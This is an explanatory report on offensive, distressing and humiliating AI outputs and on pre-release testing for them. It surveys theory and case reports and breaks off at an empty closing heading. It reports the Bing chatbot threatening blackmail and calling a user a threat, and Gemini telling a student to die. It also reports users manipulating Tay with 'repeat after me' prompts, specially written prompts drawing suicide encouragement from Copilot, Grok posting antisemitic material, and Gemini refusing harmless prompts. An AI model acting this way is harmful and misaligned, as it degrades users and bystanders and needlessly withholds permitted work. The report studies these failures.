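# Offensive, distressing and humiliating AI outputs, and how organisations try to foresee them before release

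## What makes an output offensive, distressing or humiliating

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, draw, speak or label pictures sometimes produce outputs that insult, upset or degrade people. An output is anything the system produces that a person may see or hear, such as a paragraph, picture, label, summary or synthetic voice. A chatbot may mock its user, an image generator may put a real woman's face on a naked body, and a photo app may attach a racist label to a family's holiday pictures. Some of the people affected are users, who operate the system or talk to it, while others have never used it. Organisations that build such systems try to find the worst outputs before the public does, through written reviews, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and automated tests.

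How much of this harm an organisation can foresee depends first on what it looks for. The words "offensive", "distressing" and "humiliating" describe different events, although people often use them interchangeably, and a test that catches one can miss the others.

### Three reactions

Three invented cases illustrate the differences between offence, distress and humiliation. A user asks a chatbot for a recipe for a fast day, and the reply includes a joke about her religion. She feels offence, meaning resentment at an affront. A man asks an assistant to shorten a letter from his hospital, and the first line of the summary tells him that his cancer has spread. He feels distress, meaning fear, grief or shock, although the summary is accurate and polite and nobody has affronted him. A meeting tool sends a whole department notes that describe a speaker who stammers as "confused and hard to follow".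 She is humiliated, meaning lowered in her own eyes or in other people's.

Offence, distress and humiliation mix in practice. Leidner, Sheikh and Ginges (2012), in *Affective Dimensions of Intergroup Humiliation*, compared the experience of humiliation between groups with anger and with shame. They found that humiliation combined the outrage at others found in anger with the powerlessness found in shame, and came with little guilt. A complaint that sounds only angry may therefore come from someone who also feels humiliated.

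People who think a put-down is unjust usually blame whoever delivered it and keep their opinion of themselves. Humiliated people think the put-down is unjust but still take it to heart, which psychologists call the paradox of humiliation. *The opposite roles of injustice and cruelty* attributes this to the cruel intentions they see behind the put-down. It is unclear how this applies to software. One person may see malice in a chatbot's insult, or in the company that sold the chatbot, while another may see a faulty product and not take the insult to heart.

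### Feinberg on offence

The fullest philosophical treatment of offence comes from the theory of criminal law. Liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill hold that the law's main purpose is to stop people from harming others. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued in *Offense to Others* (1985) that the state may sometimes also restrict conduct that only offends.

Feinberg defines offence broadly. In a passage in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), he separates unhappy experiences that hurt from those that offend. The second group includes disgust, shocked sensibilities, irritation, anxiety, embarrassment, shame, boredom, resentment at an affront, and some kinds of anger and fear. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, identifies two features these states share. They capture a person's attention, so that she cannot easily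 think about anything else while the cause is nearby, and she cannot be in such a state without feeling it. Harm, by contrast, is for Feinberg a wrongful setback to someone's interests, which can happen without the victim's knowledge.

Because offensive conduct captures people's attention, Feinberg's main analogy is to a nuisance, such as a foul smell or a piercing noise. Such conduct sets back no interest, but it stops people from getting on with what they were doing and so reduces their liberty. To persuade the reader, he tells a series of stories set on a public bus. The reader is on the way to an important appointment, and nearby passengers eat vomit, perform sex acts with an animal or mutilate a corpse. Feinberg expects the reader to want this stopped even though nobody on the bus is harmed.

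This gives the state a reason to step in, but other considerations can outweigh it. According to Simpson, it matters how strong the offence is, how many people feel it, whether they could have avoided it or chose to expose themselves to it, whether the offender acted from malice, and whether the conduct serves an important end. The behaviour must also violate somebody's rights, according to Pomona College's course notes, *Feinberg on Offense*.

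Feinberg's factors sort AI outputs fairly well, even though a company needs far less justification to drop a feature than a state needs to jail someone. A user can close a chat window to avoid an offensive reply, but that option doesn't help a woman whose face a stranger has pasted into a pornographic image. A novelist who asks for a gory scene has chosen the gore, and a court interpreter who runs a racist letter through a translation tool needs the slurs in the result. Malice is the factor that fits worst, because if there is any, it is that of the user who typed the request.

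Some critics who accept the balancing, including Andrew von Hirsch and A. P. Simester, would count only offence that people take reasonably. Simpson worries more about feedback, conjecturing that when the law protects people from offence, it also trains them to take more of it, which raises the total. He separates raw offence, the instant recoil from a nasty sight, from processed offence, which grows as a person broods on what the event meant. A woman who unexpectedly sees a stranger's genitals recoils in any case, but she is much more likely to dwell on it if he is a flasher than if his clothing slipped on a sports field. Someone who rates an output in a few seconds, without context, registers mostly raw offence.

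### Humiliation as a fact and as a feeling

For Feinberg, offence exists only where somebody feels it. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argued in *The Decent Society* (1996) that humiliation does not depend on feelings in this way. He defines a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate people, and an institution humiliates a person when it gives them sound reason to think their self-respect has been injured. The social theorist Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, quotes Margalit on poverty, where he sets aside how poor people feel and asks "whether they have a sound reason for feeling that way". A person can feel humiliated without good reason, or have good reason and feel nothing because they have found a way to keep the treatment from affecting them.

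Margalit describes three forms of humiliation: treating people as beasts, machines or subhumans; acting so that they lose basic control; and rejecting them from the human family. He does not make intention a requirement, so clerks, police officers and teachers acting for an institution can degrade people without meaning to insult them. His account is therefore fairly easy to apply to software, where a company may deploy a system to millions of people without anyone having intended a particular sentence it produces.

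It is unclear who should decide what counts as a sound reason. Lukes accepts that some cases are beyond serious doubt, but argues that in the rest Margalit's criteria only raise the same question again, and that they help least when the humiliation lies in a symbol that people interpret differently. Margalit does offer a presumption in favour of how vulnerable minorities interpret gestures directed at them. This helps a reviewer who knows the group's interpretation, but perhaps nobody from the group has seen the output before release. Lukes would rather narrow the subject to what he calls ascriptive humiliation, in which people with power mistreat others for what they are (their sex, age, body or group) and not for anything they have done.

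In *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* (2000), Daniel Statman rejects accounts of humiliation based on human dignity as "too detached from psychological reality". In his view, a person is humiliated when their self-respect has actually fallen or come under threat, and self-respect is itself psychological.

Berkovski (2016), in *A Naturalist View of Humiliation*, makes a related objection to defining humiliation as an assault on someone's humanity. On that definition, the victim's pain doesn't help explain why humiliation is wrong, and ordinary taunting hardly counts as humiliation. He treats humiliation as a larger form of embarrassment, in which a person's image in front of others is damaged, most effectively by ridicule. Shame differs because it can be felt in private. A man who reads in his late grandfather's diary that he is lazy and dishonest feels ashamed, and perhaps reforms. If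 his uncle says the same in front of their tennis partners, he feels humiliated and starts a row. By this test, the meeting notes are humiliating. A chatbot's insult to a user who is alone is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the chatbot counts as an audience.

The disagreement affects how to test outputs. If humiliation is a feeling, testers can find it by showing people outputs and recording their reactions. If it depends on whether someone has sound reasons to feel humiliated, somebody has to read the output and judge what it says about the person, whatever anyone feels. Suppose the woman who stammers never opens the meeting notes, while her colleagues pass them round and laugh. A survey of her feelings would find no problem, but a careful reader of the notes would. In the hospital letter example, the summary says nothing bad about the patient, so only his reaction, or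 somebody's guess at it, reveals that it did damage.

Before release, judging an output's content is easier than recording people's reactions to it, because it needs only the output and a reader. But judging content will always be a weak way to identify distress, which depends on how an output relates to a particular person's life. Recording reactions requires the right participants, and they often disagree with one another.

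Researchers have built few tools for measuring whether AI systems respect people's dignity. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers, mostly from 2017 to 2023. About nine-tenths of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and dignity shared the remaining tenth with six other principles. About 57 percent of the measures assessed the model, 43 percent its outputs, and a quarter the exchange between user and output, with some overlap. All the dignity measures were in this last group. The search closed in early 2024, so the count omits newer work.

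### Harms to groups

Fairness research has mostly judged outputs by their content, focusing on harm to groups rather than individuals. Its central term is representational harm, which means portraying a social group as lesser, stereotyping it or leaving it out. Researchers usually contrast this with allocational harm, where a system unfairly deprives people of a job, a loan or some other opportunity.

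In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) described four kinds of representational harm in image tagging. Image-tagging software attaches descriptive words to pictures so that people can search their photos or blind users can learn what a picture shows. Reifying means treating a social category as natural and fixed, as when a tagger sorts faces into exactly two genders. Stereotyping occurs when, for example, a tagger labels photographs of female doctors "nurse". Demeaning means suggesting that members of a group deserve less respect than others. Google Photos notoriously did this when it tagged an image of Black people "gorillas", and a tagger also does it by labelling a religious group's wedding clothes "costume". Erasing means failing to recognise a group or things tied to its identity, as when a tagger erases Judaism by having words for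 Christian objects but none for a menorah.

Katzman and colleagues insist that these harms affect the standing of a whole group, and therefore all its members. They class a related wrong, sorting people into social categories without their consent, as a harm to individuals.

The gorilla case also shows why these harms are hard to foresee. Neither the word nor the photograph would trouble a reviewer alone, and a reviewer has to know the history of the comparison to foresee that pairing them would be degrading. Katzman and colleagues think it is probably impossible to list all such pairings in advance. Fixing one harm can also cause another. If a developer deletes all tags for social groups, the tagger no longer reifies those groups but erases them instead. Katzman and colleagues suggest basing the choice on how the tagger will be used. A social media company might remove the tags, whereas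 the makers of a tool for blind people might judge that leaving them out is worse than occasionally getting one wrong.

In this literature, "harm" sometimes means what a system does and sometimes what happens to people as a result. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, separates the two using the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that saying something is a way of doing something. Every utterance has three aspects. "Can you pass the salt?" is a series of words (the locution) that makes a request (the illocution) and may lead someone to pass the salt (the perlocution). For an AI system, the illocution is the system's behaviour, and harm is part of the perlocution, the effects of that behaviour in the world.

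In a hypothetical example, a librarian asks an assistant how to introduce a new online booking system, and the reply includes the line "Older visitors are all hopeless with computers, so just do it for them."

Corvi and colleagues define a stereotyping act as one that presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike other groups, and treats a particular trait as a mark of truly belonging. The first half of the sentence does this by ascribing one characteristic to everyone in the group, which implies that a retired programmer of seventy-four doesn't truly belong. "Older visitors are all wise" would also be a stereotype, even though the trait is a good one.

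A demeaning act also sets a group apart and lowers it, but doesn't treat the trait as a requirement for belonging to the group. "Hopeless" matches one of the patterns that Corvi and colleagues list, stigmatising people for lacking a positive quality. "Just do it for them" comes close to another, recommending that adults be treated like children. Two careful people could classify "hopeless with computers" differently, since the border with stereotyping depends on whether the sentence presents clumsiness as part of being old.

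An erasing act oversimplifies a social hierarchy and so hides differences that matter. The word "all" could be read as erasing because it excludes older people who are good with computers, though that reading is a stretch. "Nobody over seventy uses a computer" would be a clearer example.

Corvi and colleagues hold that the system slightly reinforces a harmful hierarchy, in this case the ranking of young over old, at the moment it produces the sentence. Other effects may follow later. The librarian may cancel a computer course, or a visitor may read the line over her shoulder and feel insulted. Reading outputs will not reveal these later effects. Corvi and colleagues make the same point about people's diminished ability to take part in public debate, which they think researchers can probably best measure by following human behaviour over time.

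The scheme covers only language, and only particular utterances rather than patterns across thousands of them. It fits erasure least well. Katzman and colleagues hold that silence can be a harm, but a missing menorah tag leaves no sentence to classify. A later analysis, *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), points out that Corvi and colleagues define an erasing act but never quite define erasure. It speculates that, on their definition, an empty reply could count as an improvement on a statement that some group does not exist.

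Clear definitions matter to the people who run the tests. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models. All twelve had passed over publicly available measures because these did not fit their own system closely enough. Seven said that the concepts behind the measures lacked a clear definition or any link to existing theory. One described ending up with a number and then having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" The study cannot show how common these problems are, and does not claim to, because it covered only twelve people, some of them found through the researchers' own contacts.

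### Harms to individual minds

None of these categories covers the hospital summary or a chatbot that calls a user a pathetic failure without referring to any group. A different tradition is more useful for such cases.

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) starts from system safety, a branch of engineering that spread through the nuclear and aviation industries from the 1950s. System safety has traditionally focused on physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. It considers psychological effects mainly as causes of accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions. Fearnley and colleagues want AI safety assessments to aim to prevent psychological harm, both emotional and cognitive, for its own sake. They cite the precedent of social media, where concern about users' mental health helped bring in new regulation.

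Fearnley and colleagues deliberately leave systemic harms, such as discrimination and the erosion of democratic norms, out of safety assessment. Government bodies and research institutes have urged assessors to include them, but Fearnley and colleagues argue that this would stretch safety to cover many other undesirable outcomes, and that existing methods for assessing risk would be inadequate. They leave those harms to "ethical AI", a wider field than safety.

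The proposal illustrates systemic harm with a taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues, which lists representational harm first. A safety assessment that followed the proposal would therefore cover the visitor hurt by the library sentence but leave out the group it belittles. That split is awkward, but defensible if somebody also assesses the harm to the group.

Company guidance can also fail to separate these harms from others. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, written for product teams, has six categories: inaccurate, incomplete, biased, inappropriate or unsafe, non-transparent, and overreliance. Offensive output falls under "inappropriate or unsafe", along with content that could put people in danger, and neither distress nor humiliation has its own heading. The hospital summary would pass as accurate and complete. If the patient wanted to complain, the closest choices on the recommended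 feedback form would be "Unsafe or problematic content" and "Other", and whoever read his report would learn little about the problem from either label.

### Users and bystanders

A feedback form inside a product has a further limit, which is that only users see it. A bystander is a person whom an output affects although she did not ask for it. Bystanders come in several kinds:

- people in the picture, such as the woman in a fabricated nude;
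- people whom the output names or describes, such as the speaker in the meeting notes;
- members of a group that the output disparages or leaves out, such as the older library visitors;
- bereaved people, when an output recalls or imitates someone who has died;
- people who receive or come across an output that somebody else requested, in an inbox or a news feed.

One person can be both user and bystander, such as a man who asks a chatbot about himself and gets a slanderous answer. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) also counts people inside the organisation among those at risk: developers, who come into contact with the material, and model providers, whose reputation may suffer.

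The interests of users and bystanders can be opposed. A boy who asks for a sexual image of a classmate and gets one is a satisfied user, and a test that records only users' reactions would count the output as a success. Bystanders are also less able to avoid the output, in Feinberg's sense, because they did not open the app and cannot close it, and they may hear of the output late or never. They are harder to plan for as well, because a company can recruit users and members of a group that its system might disparage, but not the particular person whom a future output will name.

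### Hazard, harm and risk

Derczynski and colleagues define three words that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a possible source of damage, such as a bottle of bleach or a swimming pool. A harm is the damage itself, such as a chemical burn or a drowning. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause a harm with how bad that harm would be. An assistant's tendency to write sentences like the one about older visitors is a hazard, and its risk depends on where people use the assistant and who reads the result. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of false information, which may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one in creative writing.

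The more outputs a feature produces, the more likely it is to degrade somebody, even if it rarely goes wrong. If a feature produces ten million outputs a day and one in a million degrades somebody, that is ten people a day.

Rismani and colleagues use a more mechanical version of the same chain. A team chooses an attribute of the system, measures it and sets a threshold. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the system is in a hazardous state that may lead to harm. In the papers they reviewed, there was often little explanation of how the measures relate to what people experience, or of what value should make a developer change the design.

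These definitions are hard to reconcile with the speech-act account. If nobody ever reads the library sentence, it has done no damage in the sense that a burn or a drowning is damage, but Corvi and colleagues hold that such a sentence hardens a hierarchy as soon as it is produced. An organisation that follows Derczynski and colleagues will therefore try to estimate how many people an output would hurt and how badly, while one that follows Corvi and colleagues can simply count outputs of a certain kind. Before release, counting is much easier than estimating harm, because no member of the public has yet seen the system's outputs.

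In a release review, an organisation weighs such risks and decides whether to release a system or feature, and on what conditions. The stages typically include a description of the system and its intended uses; a written impact assessment, which lists uses, affected people, possible harms and safeguards; red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system produce bad outputs; automated tests; a decision on release; and monitoring afterwards.

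## Case reports of outputs that hurt people

Much of what the public knows about harmful outputs comes from case reports, detailed accounts of single events that journalists usually assemble from screenshots, interviews and company statements. The nine cases below are grouped by how the output came about, because the cause affects who could have noticed the danger. An engineer can find a labelling error in a photo app before anyone installs it, but a chatbot that strangers coax into racism may show no problem until its release.

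### A wrong label

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, opened Google Photos and found an album titled "Gorillas" that contained pictures of him and a friend, who is also Black. The app was a month old and sorted users' photographs by what they appeared to show. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. A Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, replied within hours, and the company apologised and removed the label.

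Google never published a full explanation. Zunger wrote that the software had once labelled people of all races as dogs, which suggests that it was generally poor at telling faces from animals. Two former employees told The New York Times in 2023 that the training pictures had included too few Black people. Both accounts may be right. Unless designers arrange otherwise, training an image classifier treats all mistakes as equally bad. Labelling a Black man a gorilla is then treated as no worse than labelling a white man a dog, although it is more offensive because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries.

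Google's lasting remedy was to block the word "gorilla". When Wired tested the app in 2018 with tens of thousands of animal pictures, searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing. The New York Times ran a smaller test in May 2023, almost eight years after the apology, and found that the app still could not find a gorilla, nor could Apple's. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. That is hard to dispute for personal photos, since few people need to search them for gorillas. But the block only hides the error, and outsiders cannot tell whether the software would still make it.

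Google had a warning about a week before it released Google Photos. In May 2015, newspapers reported that new automatic tagging on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had labelled a portrait of a Black man "ape". It had also labelled a white woman "ape" and a picture of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym", so a reader could have concluded that the software was generally inaccurate. Anyone at Google who knew about the dogs and had read about Flickr could have predicted the gorilla album. It is not publicly known whether anyone there knew both.

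### Hostile users

Microsoft opened a Twitter account for its chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft intended it to learn from its conversations. Within hours some users were sending it racist and sexist slogans, which led it to post similar things to other people. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts.

Many of the worst posts were messages that users had dictated to Tay by first writing "repeat after me". Others were not dictated. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up", and another post denied that Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former athlete, was a real woman. The users who provoked these posts got what they wanted, while the posts degraded bystanders, including Jenner and anyone from a targeted group who came across them.

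Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small number of users. It apologised and promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. A week later, staff testing Tay accidentally put it back online. It posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second, and Microsoft took it offline again.

Microsoft had considered abuse before it released Tay, which gave prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, including Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014. In its apology, the company described user studies and stress tests but admitted a critical oversight about this particular attack. It also had a reassuring precedent in Xiaoice, a similar chatbot that had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations in China without a major incident. But those conversations took place on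 other platforms and proved a poor guide to Twitter. IBM's experience with Watson, its quiz-playing computer, was less reassuring, because Watson picked up swearing from Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary, and IBM had to filter it out.

Microsoft never said publicly whether engineers had built in Tay's "repeat after me" function or Tay had learned the behaviour from its conversations, so it is unclear how easily a tester could have found the problem. Anyone who knew about a built-in function could have tried it with a slur in under a minute, but a tester could have found a learned behaviour only by chance.

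### Bad placement

Some outputs hurt only because of what appears next to them. The best-known early example involved very simple software rather than AI. In December 2014 Facebook offered its users a "Year in Review", an album of their most prominent pictures from the year. Eric Meyer, an American web designer, had avoided making one because his daughter Rebecca had died of brain cancer that June, on her sixth birthday. Facebook advertised the feature in his news feed anyway. The advertisement showed Rebecca's face, surrounded by drawings of people dancing at a party, with a cheerful line about what his year had looked like.

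Meyer described this on his blog on Christmas Eve. Neither the photograph nor the drawings would have troubled anyone alone. The program probably chose the picture because it had drawn many reactions from his friends. For most people, many reactions usually mean a happy event, but a picture can also draw them when a child is dying. The product manager, Jonathan Gheller, apologised to him. Meyer suggested that Facebook should not fill in a picture until it knew that the person wanted to see one, and should offer people the feature instead of pushing it at them.

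Facebook had made a related mistake five years earlier, in 2009, when its software prompted people to get back in touch with friends who had died. The company responded by publicising a way to turn a dead person's account into a memorial, but this could not help when the dead person was a six-year-old with no account.

In October 2023, Microsoft's news service republished a Guardian article about a 21-year-old woman whom police had found dead at a school in Sydney. Beside the article, Microsoft's software placed an AI-generated poll in which readers could vote on whether she had died by murder, accident or suicide. Many readers thought the Guardian had written the poll, and some demanded the dismissal of a reporter who had nothing to do with it. The poll could have harmed the woman's family and friends, the readers and the reporter, though none of them had requested it.

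Microsoft switched off generated polls on all news articles and said that a poll should not have appeared beside a story of this kind. It did not publicly explain the error. Most likely, the software based each poll on the article's topic without adequately checking whether a poll was appropriate. A reviewer who saw only the question might have approved it, because it would be harmless beside an episode guide to a detective series.

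Anna Bateson, the chief executive of the Guardian's parent company, wrote to Microsoft's president that the newspaper had previously asked Microsoft not to put experimental AI features next to its journalism. The Guardian's objection was general, and it had not predicted this poll. Two items on Microsoft's own pages had also embarrassed the company that summer and autumn. A travel guide recommended the Ottawa food bank to tourists and suggested arriving on an empty stomach, and the headline of a syndicated obituary called a dead basketball player "useless".

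### Hostility towards the user

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes referred to itself as Sydney, an internal codename, and some of its conversations turned hostile. Marvin von Hagen had published Microsoft's hidden instructions to the chatbot. When he asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his post and called him a potential threat. Another message threatened to blackmail and ruin Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor. Other messages accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s, and told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that the chatbot loved him and that he did not love his wife. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

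Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and give its replies a tone the company had not intended. Ten days after the launch, the company limited conversations to five turns and made the chatbot end them when users asked about its feelings. Many users complained that these changes had made the chatbot useless, and Microsoft later raised the limit to thirty turns.

It is harder to establish whether Microsoft could have known. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Within about a week of that interview, reporters pointed to a post on Microsoft's support forum dated 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the preview. In it, a user under the name Deepa Gupta complained that Sydney was misbehaving and included an exchange in which the chatbot called the user "irrelevant and doomed" and wrote that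 nobody would listen to a complaint.

The evidence for this earlier warning is mixed. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that it had been testing a chatbot under that codename in India since late 2020 and had used what it learned. The forum post existed, and other trial users had complained too. But the exchange is the user's own transcript, which no outside party has authenticated, and there is no public evidence that the people who approved the launch had read the complaints. Ordinary users had apparently encountered the problem and reported it to the company, but in a place where the right people may not have looked.

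In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. After a series of ordinary questions, and without provocation, Gemini produced a message addressed to him personally that called him a burden on society and ended by asking him to die. Reddy told CBS News that it had frightened him for more than a day. His sister, who was with him, was also shaken, and the family worried about what such a message could do to someone who was alone and already thinking of suicide.

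Google said the reply was nonsensical and broke its rules, and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. The company did not explain what caused the reply. Some readers of the published conversation suspected a hidden instruction, but nobody has shown that there was one.

Google knew that chatbots could produce this kind of message. Sydney was famous by then, and in February 2024 people had used specially written prompts to get threats and encouragement to suicide from Microsoft's Copilot, Bing's successor. But testing before release can still miss a rare message. If ordinary homework questions set off such a message once in ten million conversations, a team that tested a hundred thousand would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it.

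### A correction that misfired

In February 2024 Google caused offence with a change to Gemini that was meant to avoid it. Image generators learn from pictures on the internet and tend to draw a white man when asked for a doctor or a chief executive, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, users who asked for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope or German soldiers of 1943 got pictures almost exclusively of Black, Asian, First Nations and other non-white people. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people while accepting the same requests for other groups, according to Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*.

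Conservative commentators took offence at what they saw as an ideological campaign against white people and their history. Others objected to seeing Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms, which put members of groups that the Nazis persecuted or despised in the place of the persecutors. In the terms of Katzman and colleagues, an attempt to stop erasing some groups had erased others and falsified history.

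Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people three weeks after introducing it. It then explained the failure fairly clearly, which is unusual among these cases. Google said the tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people was plainly wrong, and that the model had separately become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts. In *Gemini AI controversy highlights AI racial bias challenge*, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, similarly described the episode as a completely failed attempt to correct for bias. She also asked whether companies should decide what fair representation looks like. *Incident 645* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the historical pictures alongside complaints about Gemini's answers on Chinese and Indian politics.

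OpenAI had made a similar correction in 2022, when it changed its image generator DALL-E 2 to show more varied people if a prompt did not specify race or sex. Users soon found evidence that it worked by adding words to their prompts. When they asked for a person holding a sign, the sign sometimes read "black" or "female". A reviewer who knew this could have asked how such a change would affect a prompt that specifies race only indirectly, as "Viking" does. Nine days after the suspension, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the failure was mostly due to a lack of thorough testing. He was probably right, because ordinary prompts produced the faulty pictures and a tester would not have needed luck to find them.

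### Changed instructions

A company can also cause harm by editing a few lines of a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Like most chatbots, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, works from such a prompt. It answers people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok began to post antisemitic material. It called itself "MechaHitler", treated a Jewish-sounding surname as a sign of hatred for white people and named Hitler as the best person to deal with such hatred. At users' request, it also posted graphic descriptions of Will Stancil, a political commentator in Minnesota, being raped. Stancil and the Jewish people whom Grok disparaged were bystanders, and the posts were public immediately.

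xAI deleted many of the posts and for a time stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later it apologised and published its account of the cause. A change to the code that prepared Grok's instructions had been live for 16 hours. The instructions included lines about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, about replying like a human and about reflecting the tone and context of the post. In a thread full of extremist posts, an instruction to reflect the tone made Grok produce more extremism. xAI said it had identified the lines responsible by running experiments in which it removed parts of the instructions. If so, the cause is better established than in most of the other cases, although the evidence comes from the company itself.

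Two months earlier, a different change to the instructions had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI called that change unauthorised. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from altering them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring. So by July the company knew from experience that a small edit could do great damage within hours. It has not explained how the July change got through. Testing the new instructions on hostile threads would probably have exposed the problem, since Grok encountered such threads on X within a day. Around the end of the year, Grok drew wider condemnation over sexualised images of real people.

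### Stereotyped safety advice

In the most recent case, the output looked like responsible advice. Google's software writes summaries, called AI Overviews, and places them above the search results. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that searches for "I'm alone with" followed by the name of a group returned very different summaries depending on the group. Tangermann and Christian confirmed this on 20 August in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026). When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", they got a summary with advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. The summary also described being alone with another person as a concern only if you feel threatened, then mentioned the emergency services again. They got similar advice about Indians. *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*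 (Drecksler, 2026) reports that the advice for a Briton was to offer tea and remark on the weather.

Other people then tried similar queries about various groups. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, reproduced a warning about Muslims but found none for Christians or Hindus. A French comedian known as Alicia C'est Tout compared an Italian with an Algerian in a video that made the story prominent in France. According to Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, the query about the Italian returned "charm" and lively conversation, while the one about the Algerian returned police numbers.

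The people insulted were mostly bystanders. Omar Suleiman, a Palestinian-American imam, accused Google of casual Islamophobia and asked his followers to repeat the search. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reports that the answer about Muslims also recommended treating the person with "standard human respect", while the answer about an Israeli described "an individual, just like anyone else". A Muslim who compares the two answers sees an Israeli's ordinary humanity presented as obvious and a Muslim's as something to remember in an emergency.

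The comparison makes these answers degrading. Somebody who types "I'm alone with" followed by a description may be frightened, and an emergency number could help her. A reviewer who read only the answer about Africans might have thought it clumsy but well meant. To see the problem, the reviewer would have had to change one word of the prompt and compare the two answers.

The pattern was less consistent than the first reports implied. A search about a Haitian brought a reply that nationality makes no difference. *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026) describes tests that the Italian fact-checking site Facta ran on 26 and 27 August with about 45 nationalities. A woman who searched in Italian got the same warning about Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian and Albanian men, and none about Indian or Chinese men. When Facta reversed the sexes, only searches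 about Albanian women brought a warning. Facta also confirmed what some users had posted in Google's defence, that warnings appeared for "Christian" and "white person" but not for "Muslim" or "black person".

Google replied on X on 20 August that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It added that results vary a lot between searches and that the inconsistent warnings were not unique to any one group. According to Drecksler, Google told the news site Futurism that the warnings were partly caused by the word "alone", which had triggered a safety flag. This fits the fact that a search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach still brought the warning after the nationality searches had turned neutral.

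The flag explains why a warning could appear, but not why a phrase about an Algerian triggered one and a phrase about an Italian did not. Any explanation of that difference is inference. Hajdari cites experts, in general terms, as saying that models tend to reproduce stereotypes that recur in their training text. Tests by the French outlet Next support this, since Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all gave more favourable answers about Western nationalities than about several African ones, and all three flagged Romani people as dangerous. Chance may also have played a part. Mitra, who researches search engines, says that results probably differ by place, time and user, and that Google may be picking at random among several possible answers. Stereotypes in the training text probably contributed, but they do not easily explain the warnings about Christians and white people, and none of these reports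 measured how often each phrase triggered a warning.

The fix was also uneven. By 26 August, HuffPost's earlier searches no longer gave the same results, but Facta was still getting the warnings in Italian that day and the next. Google may have corrected some languages or phrasings before others.

Several signs of trouble had appeared earlier that summer. In June, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) reported that the summaries were answering search phrases as if the user were talking to them. A search for "you mean a lot to me" got a reply that seemed to flirt. Treating "I'm alone with an Indian" as a cry for help could be the same fault, though nobody has shown a link. A closer sign came in July, when users found that the summaries for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor differed in style. *Google Blames Website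 For Race Based AI Overview Response* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reported that Google blamed the websites the answer drew on. The users had found the difference by changing one word, the same method that exposed the August answers three weeks later.

Google was also under pressure to take danger seriously. In July, Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reported that Google's AI search features had failed all five of researchers' tests for severe harm. The researchers had run more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children of 11 and 15. Google's *Comment L’IA protège notre moteur de recherche* had described how Search uses machine learning to detect queries from people in a personal crisis and show them reliable help. No source connects that system to the August answers. But the designers of any such system have to trade off missing frightened people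 against warning people who are not frightened, and a stereotype can influence which searches the system treats as coming from frightened people.

Models from companies other than Google posed the same hazard. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026) linked the episode to StereoTales, a study by the testing company Giskard. The study covered 23 models, including some from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in ten languages. All 23 reproduced harmful associations.

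### What a case can prove, and the problem of hindsight

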